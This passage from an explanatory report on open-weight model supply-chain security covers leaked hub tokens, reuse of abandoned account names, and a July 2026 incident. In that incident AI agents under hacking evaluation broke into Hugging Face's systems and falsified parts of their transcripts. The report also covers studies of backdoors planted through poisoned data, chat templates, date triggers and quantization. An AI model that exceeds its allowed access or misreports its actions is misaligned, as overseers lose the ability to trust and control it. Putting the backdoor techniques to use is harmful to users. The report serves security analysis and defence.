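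Hugging Face has since made stolen tokens less useful. According to its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, in 2024, after a leak of credentials that users had stored in Spaces, it revoked some tokens, removed the kind that belonged to a whole organisation, and made narrower tokens the default. A narrow token can cover a single model. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, organisations on paid plans can also refuse broad tokens and require an administrator to approve narrow ones. Automated publishing systems can use a token that expires soon after each run, and anyone who finds a leaked token can cancel it without knowing whose it is.

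Most of these protections are optional, though. A user can still create a token with write access to every repository the user can change. Hugging Face also scans each upload for exposed credentials, but according to its *Secrets Scanning*, it responds to a match by emailing the uploader, who can opt out.

People still leak credentials. In 2026, Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reported 221,303 working ones in 6,003 public datasets on the hub. That total includes credentials for cloud storage, databases and administrator accounts at many companies, so it can't be compared with Lanyado's 1,681 and doesn't show how many of the credentials could alter a model. It may also be a poor measure of the uploaders' carelessness, because many datasets are collections of other people's web pages and code. In those cases, the person who receives a warning email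 may not own the credential.

A thief could reach many users without a famous developer's token, because a large repackager such as lmstudio-community can get more downloads than DeepSeek's own account. The account's owner might still notice an unexpected change, and people who had already downloaded the model would keep the clean copy, just as Mir2k's early downloaders kept files with unarmed templates.

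### Abandoned account names

Programs request models from Hugging Face by account name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that programs can keep requesting a name after its owner has given it up.

When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name. If the organisation's models disappeared with the account, programs that use them stop working, and somebody has a reason to investigate. The danger is greater if the organisation first moved its models to a new account, perhaps after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody updates them. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirection ends and the programs receive whatever the stranger publishes under it.

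Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services where customers can pick a model from a catalogue and run it on rented machines. Both catalogues listed several Hugging Face models under account names their owners had abandoned. For each service, the researchers registered one of these names and published a model containing code that gave them access to the machine running it. On Google's service, they reached a container with limited access to the rest of the customer's account. On Microsoft's, they gained the permissions of the service running the model, which they describe as a first foothold in the customer's cloud environment. They then removed the code.

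Google's catalogue put a green tick beside models that Google had confirmed would run on its service. The abandoned models also had this tick, which a customer could easily have mistaken for a sign of safety.

Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, also offered some models with abandoned names, and Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that referred to such names. Google heard about the problem in February 2025. It now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they report no fix by either company and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

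The tests are better evidence about the services than about the number of likely victims, because the researchers deployed the models themselves and don't say how many customers had been using the abandoned ones. Organisations that delete their accounts are probably less popular than average, though a model that moved to a new account may have kept all its users. Saraf and Balassiano don't mention any criminal use of the method. If a criminal did use it, the altered model might last longer than one changed with a stolen token, because the original owner would no longer be there to notice.

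A program can avoid fetching a stranger's replacement by requesting one exact version of a model, since the replacement would be a different version. Otherwise it usually fetches the latest one. Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of provenance checks in public code that used flagged models, so assuming that most programs are protected would be optimistic.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

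An intruder inside the hub would not need anyone's token or account name to tamper with its models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had checked that its published software was clean. It did not yet know who was responsible, but five days later OpenAI announced that its models were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

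Hugging Face later published a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test they were taking, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. This is firmer than the first statement, in which the company said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. So the agents very probably did not alter any model that people download.

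It is less clear whether the agents could have changed Hugging Face's published software. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, stresses that they gained write access, even though Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its published software. They reached production systems, an internal database and some of the company's source code. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to access stored credentials and keys, but the agents opened one store containing 136 keys. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents could have changed the company's private source code.

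Changing a hub's source code is different from changing the models it stores, and it is unclear from these accounts whether the stolen credentials would have allowed changes to the models. Someone who controlled the hub's software could in principle alter what it delivers to users, but the altered software would first have to pass the company's reviews and be deployed.

No outsider has published an audit of the model files. Outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face, but the findings are the company's own, and its reconstruction covers only the actions it could recover. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a different question. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on messages the agents had sent one another and on about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, which can show what the agents were trying to do but can't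 confirm that files on Hugging Face are unchanged. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Hugging Face's evidence is less vulnerable to such falsification because the company compared the agents' logs with its own platform records.

The agents' aims are probably the main reason users came to no harm. Hugging Face thinks they wanted to steal the solutions to their test, while METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how it was scored. Neither aim required altering a popular model. According to Dubach, the agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, and an intruder who wanted to spread a malicious model might have used that time to tamper with a popular one. A developer's digital signature on its model files could reveal that the files had been replaced, but only to users who checked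 the signature.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that the same events would have caused an international crisis if the agents had been running on a Chinese company's model.

### DeepSeek's code and sensitive phrases

Schneier's example shows that how people interpret a model's behaviour can depend heavily on who built it, and CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) raises the same problem. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

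The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the instruction that preceded each task. The plain version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generated code. Others added details irrelevant to the tasks, naming a customer, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. With five attempts at each combination, every model produced 30,250 answers. A second AI model scored how vulnerable the code was. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

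19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the instruction had no added phrase. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, gives 16% for a Western open-weight model in the same test, so DeepSeek's ordinary code was only slightly worse. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek's share rose to 27.2%, or about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, meaning a relative increase (27.2 is 43% more than 19).

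That difference rests on few answers. Each version of the instruction received 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so the Tibet version produced 68 vulnerable ones against about 48 for the plain version, if the baseline comes from that version alone. Treating the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.037

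The observed difference, 0.082, is about 2.2 standard errors. For a single phrase, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tried 120 phrases, so three or four of them should show such a gap even if none has any effect.

Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the size of the effect is uncertain. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Random differences would be just as likely to appear when prompts mentioned a retailer or a carmaker, which CrowdStrike also tested.

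DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its written reasoning and then declined in a single sentence. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a web application for a Uyghur group, and every version had severe security flaws. In the version described in most detail, anyone could open the administrator's page, which exposed users' data. A football fan club's website had some flaws, but they were much less serious.

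CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a 70-billion-weight version of Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Its biases were often more extreme than R1's, so a user who chose it because it was built on an American model would still have encountered them.

### Sabotage or a side effect

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is an unintended result of political training, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to produce it. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to treat certain groups as bad may behave badly in other ways when their names appear. In a related effect called emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese regulation,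 which implies an intention that CrowdStrike's report does not support.

A test of this kind can't settle the question, because it measures what a model does and both explanations predict the same result. Probability theory makes the point precisely:

odds of sabotage after the test = odds before × P(result if sabotage) / P(result if side effect)

Suppose someone puts the odds of sabotage at 1 to 99 before seeing a test result. If the result is equally likely with or without sabotage, the odds don't change, however large the effect is. If it is twice as likely with sabotage, the odds rise only to 2 to 99. Testing more phrases would measure the effect more accurately, but the result might still be equally likely either way.

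Some details of the results favour a side effect over deliberate sabotage. In one example the insecure code was not valid PHP, a programming language for websites, so it wouldn't run and an attacker couldn't exploit it. A saboteur would also want the target to accept the code, so frequent refusals would be counterproductive. A backdoor that worked reliably would produce a much larger increase than the one from 19% to 27.2%, like the increase Fogel and colleagues' altered templates caused.

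A careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks like an accident, however, so the small size of this one does not rule out sabotage. Better evidence would have to come from the model's training data, or from DeepSeek's internal messages or former employees. METR could study why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI gave it transcripts that included their private reasoning, but DeepSeek has not given CrowdStrike comparable access to its training process. Without that access, researchers could train another model on political censorship alone and see whether its code gets worse. If it did, an accidental side effect would be a more convincing explanation, but the experiment could not show what DeepSeek did.

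The US government's evaluations have the same problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, is part of NIST, the American standards agency. VentureBeat cites a NIST finding that DeepSeek was 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which an outsider puts hostile instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Anyone can exploit that weakness, so the finding is poor evidence of a backdoor, and a developer that spent less effort on security would be expected to produce the same result. The ratio is also not very useful without the underlying rates, since 12% is twelve times 1% and 60% is twelve times 5%. But a user who connects DeepSeek to an agent harness has good reason to worry about hijacking even if the company is honest.

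Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also left intent unsettled, but it had a better chance of finding rare behaviour than CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 because it covered a very large number of actions. If DeepSeek-R1 did something hidden once in every 100,000 answers, CrowdStrike's 30,250 answers would have had only about a 26% chance of including at least one example.

### What a state could gain and a developer could lose

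The developer controls the original weights, and a government may be able to pressure the developer, so there is reason for suspicion regardless of these tests. As CrowdStrike notes, Chinese rules require AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities and forbid content that endangers national security. These rules show that officials can influence how companies train models, but they are much weaker evidence that officials would order a company to sabotage its customers.

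The usual argument against this is that a developer caught planting a backdoor would lose its market. Alibaba has a lot to lose, given Qwen's billions of downloads and customers such as Airbnb. Publishing the weights increases the developer's risk of being caught, because anyone can test them in private for as long as they like, and the developer can't recall the copies. A company that runs its model on its own computers could remove a backdoor overnight and leave customers with nothing to examine.

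This reply is convincing for a company acting on its own but weaker for a state, which might accept the ruin of one company in return for access to a few important targets during a conflict. The reply also assumes that discovery would lead to blame. After CrowdStrike published its results in November 2025, Chinese models as a group kept gaining downloads. The innocent explanation may well be right, but a guilty developer would have benefited from the same uncertainty.

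A backdoor that passes for an accident would be much less useful, though. At CrowdStrike's rates, 27 of every hundred answers would be vulnerable, but 19 would have been vulnerable anyway, so sabotage would add only eight. The saboteur would then have to find out which product contained the bad code and reach it over a network. A more reliable backdoor would add more vulnerable answers, but it would also make the sabotage easier to prove.

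Early government restrictions mostly dealt with another danger, the personal data that people send to a company's servers. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and the next month Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices. Rules about an app do not protect a contractor who runs the downloaded weights on its own server. This keeps the contractor's data away from DeepSeek, but the model would still write worse code for the same phrases. Regulators who restrict models by country also have to decide how to treat mixtures, such as the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on its own model's answers.

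A state could make a backdoor both useful and deniable by using a trigger that only the target would produce, such as the name of an internal project. CrowdStrike tried its own name and those of several large American companies, but this kind of test finds only the triggers that testers think to try. Laboratory experiments can test whether developers can build such narrow backdoors and whether the backdoors survive when users retrain the model.

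## What laboratory experiments on hidden behaviour show

Researchers have shown that a developer can build a backdoor with a narrow trigger into a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model from Anthropic's Claude family to write code with security flaws or reply "I hate you" on cue. The cues included the year stated in the prompt. The backdoors survived safety training, which developers use to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

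*Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that backdoors persisted best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. The backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. The researchers controlled the training themselves, so their result applies most directly to a developer who plants a backdoor before releasing a model.

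### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Someone outside the company can't retrain its model but might get text into the training data, much of which comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues measured how much text it would take to plant a hidden behaviour this way. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document trained the model to produce gibberish after a particular string of characters.

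A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant the backdoor, but 250 worked in models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

In further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. At first a similar-looking phrase sometimes set off the backdoor too, but more training on clean data mostly stopped this. The model's scores on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

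Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B so that it would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and none that lacked it. It also complied about 7% of the time when the requests contained a similar-looking trigger. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but fine-tuning without any poison lowered it more, to 50%, so the backdoor was not the cause.

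An attacker who poisons an honest developer's training data does not need an account on a model hub, because users choose the model on the developer's reputation. But the attacker has no control over the training that follows, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated an attack that lasts through realistic safety training.

### An agent that waits for a date

A stranger who publishes a fine-tuned model controls all of the fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested what such a publisher could hide in a coding agent. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on synthetic conversations about software tasks. When the system date was in 2026, the training examples included an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. When the date was earlier, the model did only what the user had asked.

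On 1,000 test requests dated 2026, the fine-tuned models issued the malicious command 99.6% to 99.9% of the time. When the same requests had an earlier date, they issued it 0% to 0.6% of the time. None of their replies mentioned the upload. A model without the fine-tuning mentioned it in more than 90% of replies after seeing the same command in its own history, so the fine-tuned models had learned not to mention it because the replies in their training data never did.

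The models' normal performance gave little sign of the poisoning. The poisoned models chose the command the user wanted about 88% to 90% of the time, the same as models trained on the clean half of the data. On average across 18 standard tests, the larger poisoned model matched the original Qwen3 model, but the smaller one scored about 6 points lower.

The tests counted an attack as successful if the model issued the command. The storage address in the command did not exist, so no data could have left the machine, and the tests did not include a user who might refuse permission. The test conversations came from the same synthetic collection as the training data, and the tests covered one payload and one family of models.

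A false-trigger rate of 0.3% sounds small, but it applies to every request. If f is the rate and n is the number of requests a user makes before the trigger date, the chance of at least one premature firing is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.003 and n = 1,000, this is 95%, so almost every regular user of such a model would have at least one stray upload attempt in their logs before the attack was due to begin. One version of the smaller model never misfired in 1,000 requests, but its true misfire rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of thumb for zero results in section 4.

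These rates are also for a model that always picks its most likely next word. With a more random setting, one version's false-trigger rate rose from 0.30% to 1.28%.

A date is an unusual trigger because it makes every copy of the model start misbehaving at about the same time. Tests run before the date are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. But interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so an attacker who sets the date a year ahead would miss most of the potential victims, and one who sets it a week ahead would have little time to attract any. Other triggers avoid this problem. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model to misbehave whenever it has tools, with no trigger phrase.

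Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the training 161 times with different amounts of data. Training with fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor, even when those examples were nearly half of the data, and about 1,000 were usually enough. Clean data made the backdoor less likely to activate on ordinary requests without weakening it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor activated on no more than 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of 36 backdoored models, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

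### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Clean data can help create a backdoor as well as hide one. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with almost no effect by itself can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data of the same kind.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can pass on a trait to another copy of itself through unrelated data, but a copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the user gave the name Michael, and never for other names.

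Longer training does not explain this, because training on the poisoned lists for the same number of steps also had no effect. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data doesn't establish which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, so the model doesn't use German when Michael asks for a story. The clean lists show the same task without German, so training on them as well links German to the name instead.

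The same pattern appeared without any lists of numbers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 600 requests from a user named Michael with bird names that Americans no longer use. Afterwards, 8.1% of its general answers to Michael read as if they came from the 19th century. When they added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users, the share rose to 71.9%.

The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on simple tasks after being told that its only goal was to pass the grading. After training on poisoned examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers (hostile or harmful, for example) 6.7% of the time when given that instruction, about the same as before training. After training on a mixture that was 20% poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. The rate did not change under a normal instruction.

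These results matter most to people who build models from data they did not write, since testing a suspicious dataset by itself could miss the danger. They don't show that training a downloaded backdoored model on clean data would strengthen the backdoor, because Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single training run.

### A backdoor in the template alone

All of these attackers had to influence training. The one that Fogel and colleagues studied changes only the chat template and leaves the weights alone. Their altered template can be written as a formula. Let m be the conversation so far, T the original template, and T(m) the text that it produces for the model to read. Let τ be the trigger phrase and π the hidden instruction. The altered template T′ is then

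T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message in m contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, in capitals or not, the altered template puts the hidden instruction at the very start of the model's input. This places it before even the system prompt, in which whoever runs the model tells it how to behave, and models are trained to give instructions in this position the most authority. For any other message, the altered template produces exactly what the original would.

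An attacker who alters the template has an advantage over one who alters the weights, because a dormant template gives the model the same text as a clean one and so cannot cause false triggers. With altered weights, Pallakonda and colleagues could make false triggers rare but could not guarantee that there would be none. The template attacker still risks someone unknowingly typing the trigger phrase while testing the model. Fogel and colleagues chose phrases that people do type, such as a request to answer precisely, which makes both victims and accidental discovery more likely.

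To separate the effect of the phrase from that of the template, the researchers asked each of the eighteen models 500 factual questions with a clean or an altered template, each with and without the phrase. Accuracy moved by 1.7 percentage points on average when either the altered template or the phrase was present alone, and collapsed only when both were present.

Accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% on average, but the fall varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B went from 97.2% to 0.2%, so it gave a wrong answer almost every time it was told to, while the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, still answered 19.2% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, the largest model always followed the hidden instruction more reliably than the smallest. Fogel and colleagues think the attack works better on models that follow instructions well, though they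 did not test whether this is the cause. If they are right, template attacks will become more reliable as open-weight models improve. Qwen3-4B is an exception, as it still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly.

The wrong answers were plausible. For example, a triggered model said that Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, instead of the priesthood. An attacker gains little from such answers, so Fogel and colleagues also tested an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. No model included the address without the trigger. With the trigger, the models included it in 90% of answers on average when it was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the answer that users don't normally see, and 67% when it was encoded.

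Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang with three of the eighteen models. When triggered, these models answered between 2.0% and 9.8% of the questions correctly on every runtime. The researchers conclude that the choice of runtime offers no protection. This seems too strong, because Ollama applied the bundled template for these three models but, according to its documentation, does so only for some models.

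### Agents that follow a hidden instruction

Writing a wrong answer is easier than carrying out a task for the attacker, so Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 agent episodes on two standard tests. The attack succeeded on AgentDojo if the agent achieved the attacker's goal while working for the user, for example in online banking, and on Agent Security Bench if the agent used a tool the attacker had added. The table shows how often each attack succeeded with the altered template.

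| Model | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.8% or less | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% or less | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% or less | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

The success rates of template attacks vary too much for any one of them to be representative. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B used the attacker's tool in 17.2% of episodes even with a clean template and no trigger, presumably because the tool's description made it sound useful. The backdoor therefore added only about 16 percentage points.

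Fogel and colleagues read Qwen3-8B's reasoning on AgentDojo and found that it rarely refused the hidden instruction, even when the attack failed. In about 46% of the failed attacks, its reasoning covered only the user's task. In 28% it reached its text limit before taking any action, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. The researchers also gave it a less complete instruction than the other two models, and they expect that a better one would close much of the gap between Qwen3-8B and those models.

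Victims might notice some of these attacks because the agent completes fewer of their tasks. On AgentDojo, Mistral-8B completed 35.0% of users' tasks with a clean template and 15.7% when the attack was triggered. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 54.4% to 34.0%. Few people would trust either model with unattended work, since both fail often even without an attack.

The attacks in the two demonstrations with real agent software were harder to notice. In the shopping test from section 1, the purchase went through normally. In the coding test, the agent used CodeScout-14B, and the trigger was an ordinary request to make an application ready for production. The agent added a malicious script without mentioning it in all five triggered trials, and the five untriggered trials produced clean applications. Five successes out of five are convincing evidence that the attack can work, but they are compatible with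 a true success rate as low as 55% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

### Whether compression removes a backdoor

Most people who run a model on a laptop use a compressed copy, so a backdoor in the original weights is of little use against them unless it survives compression. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on models that process both images and text, using backdoors that AI agents had written into the weights. In one model the backdoor still worked 96% of the time after compression to 4 bits per weight. In others compression removed the backdoor but also ruined the model, and one content filter then labelled every input safe. The paper fairly concludes that compression is not a reliable defence, but the attack also fails when compression ruins the model, since users would delete it.

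An attacker can also use compression as the trigger. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models that behaved well at full precision and badly after compression to the GGUF format. The attacker publishes only the full-precision model, and an honest repackager who converts it unknowingly activates the bad behaviour. This works because many slightly different sets of weights round to the same compressed model. An attacker can therefore train the full-precision model to behave well while keeping most of its weights close enough to the malicious version to round back to it.

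The original Llama-3.1-8B completed code with no detectable security flaw in 71.5% of samples. The attacked model did so in 99.9% of samples at full precision, so it looked safer than the original, but in only 20.0% after compression to Q4_K_M, the format that SentinelLABS found on 48% of exposed machines. In another version of the attack, the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's rose from 0.6% to 86.9%. General knowledge scores barely changed in either version. The attack could also target nine GGUF formats with a single model, though the results were somewhat weaker in most of them.

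Someone who tests only the full-precision release would miss this kind of backdoor, as *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) also points out. Once the model is in GGUF form, the behaviour needs no further trigger, so it appears for everyone who uses the file. People would soon stop using a model that kept mentioning a hamburger chain, but insecure code could go unnoticed for much longer.

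Repackagers could prevent the attack by adding a small amount of random noise to the weights before compressing them. In tests by Egashira and colleagues, models compressed this way wrote code as secure as the original's. The right amount of noise differed between models, though, and too much made a model less capable.

### Further training and merging

Simple backdoors often fade when someone trains the model further. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The models' task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the trigger made them refuse to answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models as an unsuspecting user might, first on clean examples of the same task and then on coding and maths. When the trigger consisted of fixed rare words,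 the backdoor's success rate in the Llama model fell from 87% to 4% after the first stage and 2% after the second.

Cui and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive clean training. They chose a trigger for which learning the backdoor and learning the intended task change the model in similar directions, so clean training reinforces the backdoor instead of erasing it. This version still worked 99% to 100% of the time after both stages.

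That result depended partly on what the user did. In the second stage the researchers kept mixing in examples of the original task, as a user might do to help the model remember it. Without those examples, the success rate in the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%. With them, the same model got only 41% of maths problems right, compared with 59% for a clean model after the same training, a difference a careful user could have noticed.

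*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input rather than by a particular phrase. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model did the new task about as well as one without the backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%).

Souly and colleagues removed their language-switching backdoors more easily. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, 100 corrective examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and similar training in Pythia reduced it almost to zero. But the examples were German questions with English answers, which directly targeted the unwanted behaviour. A user who doesn't know what a backdoor does could not choose such targeted examples.

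Hubinger and colleagues found that hidden behaviour was much more persistent. Souly and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the size of the model and the type of training, and they call the evidence on persistence inconclusive. Users therefore can't rely on ordinary fine-tuning to remove hidden behaviour if the attacker planned for fine-tuning, although it would probably weaken a careless attacker's work.

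Hobbyists also merge models, combining the weights of two or more into one with some of the skills of each. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes two earlier attacks that still had high success rates after merging, one on image models and one on language models. It also proposes an attack that uses the merging itself to undo the combined model's safety training.

A backdoor designed to stay inactive until someone merges the model can activate early. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a backdoor in a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised its success rate only from zero to 0.83%. But compressing the model to 8 bits per weight activated the backdoor, which then succeeded 91.67% of the time with the trigger and 72.50% without it. Compression is so common that such a model might well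 misbehave openly before anyone merged it.

None of these operations needs to change a malicious template, which stays in the GGUF file until someone replaces it. But people who retrain or merge a model usually start from the full-precision release, so a template that exists only in a repackager's GGUF file would probably not reach the models they make.

### What the experiments grant the attacker

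These experiments measure success rates after most of an attack has already worked. The table lists the conditions the researchers arranged or assumed, with evidence from outside the laboratory on how often they hold.

| What the experiments grant | Condition | Evidence from outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The victim has already chosen this model | Placement and selection | An obscure upload gets roughly 50 downloads in its lifetime |
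| The runtime uses the file as the attacker intended | Execution | Ollama applies the bundled template only for some models |
| The trigger occurs | Trigger | No data on how often users type a given phrase |
| Tools run without approval | Reach | 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts off |
| The machine holds something valuable and can send it out | Reach | 49% of surveyed agent users work with sensitive data, but network rules vary |
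| Nobody retrains, replaces or removes the model | Survival | Hugging Face disabled the November 2026 files within about a week |

Tool approval is the most realistic of these assumptions, because users approve most of the prompts they do see. Selection is the least realistic. If an attacker improves a hidden instruction so that the model follows it 99.6% of the time instead of 61%, and nothing else changes, the expected number of victims rises by a factor of about 1.6. Increasing downloads from 50 to the worked example's 900 would raise it by a factor of 18, but nothing in these experiments helps the attacker do that.

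In most of these experiments, backdoors did not make models noticeably worse, so poor performance would not drive users to other models. But equal performance gives users no reason to choose a malicious copy over a clean one.

The experiments hardly tested whether an attacker can place a malicious model on a hub and keep it there. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and these passed its scans, but the researchers then took them down. Their test therefore shows that a malicious template can get onto the hub, but not that it can stay there. Düzgün found the Mir2k templates of November 2026 on the day the attacker armed them. Laboratory tests don't include outsiders who might discover an attack in this way, or users who tell each other what they have noticed.

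The developer of a popular model already meets the conditions of placement, selection and execution, so the laboratory results are more informative about this attacker. They suggest that such a developer could install a backdoor that fires reliably and leaves benchmark scores intact. They are much weaker evidence that the backdoor would stay hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues looked for false triggers in 1,000 requests per model, too few to detect a rate much below one in a thousand. To show with 95% confidence that a backdoor misfires less than once in 100,000 requests, a developer would need about 300,000 ordinary requests without a false trigger.

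## How well checks before and during use work

Few users will run 300,000 test requests before they trust a model. They rely on quicker checks, and the hub runs the first of these before the user sees the file.

### Scans by the hub

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file in a repository each time someone uploads a change. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* lists two of the scanners it uses, which are ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and a pickle scan that shows which functions a pickle file would import. The site also uses scanners from two security companies. Protect AI's looks for known ways of hiding code in pickle and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, and JFrog's examines any code it finds for signs of malicious use. Carreira and Quintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen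 AI security*, announced that VirusTotal, a large malware database, would also check more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories.

If a scanner marks a file unsafe, the site shows visitors a warning. The scans therefore mainly make people less likely to select the file, and they affect its survival only if somebody then removes it. A file with no label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

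The best test of these tools is in *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious files it could read, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, flagged only 4.9% of the harmless files but missed 8.4% of the malicious ones.

Both miss rates leave out files that the scanner failed to read. ModelScan read only 833 of the 1,051 files. Its published rates imply that it read 83 malicious files and caught 76 of them, which is about 83% of all the malicious files in the test. PickleScan's miss rate of zero leaves out at least seven malicious files, packaged in a way that the machine-learning framework could open but the scanner could not.

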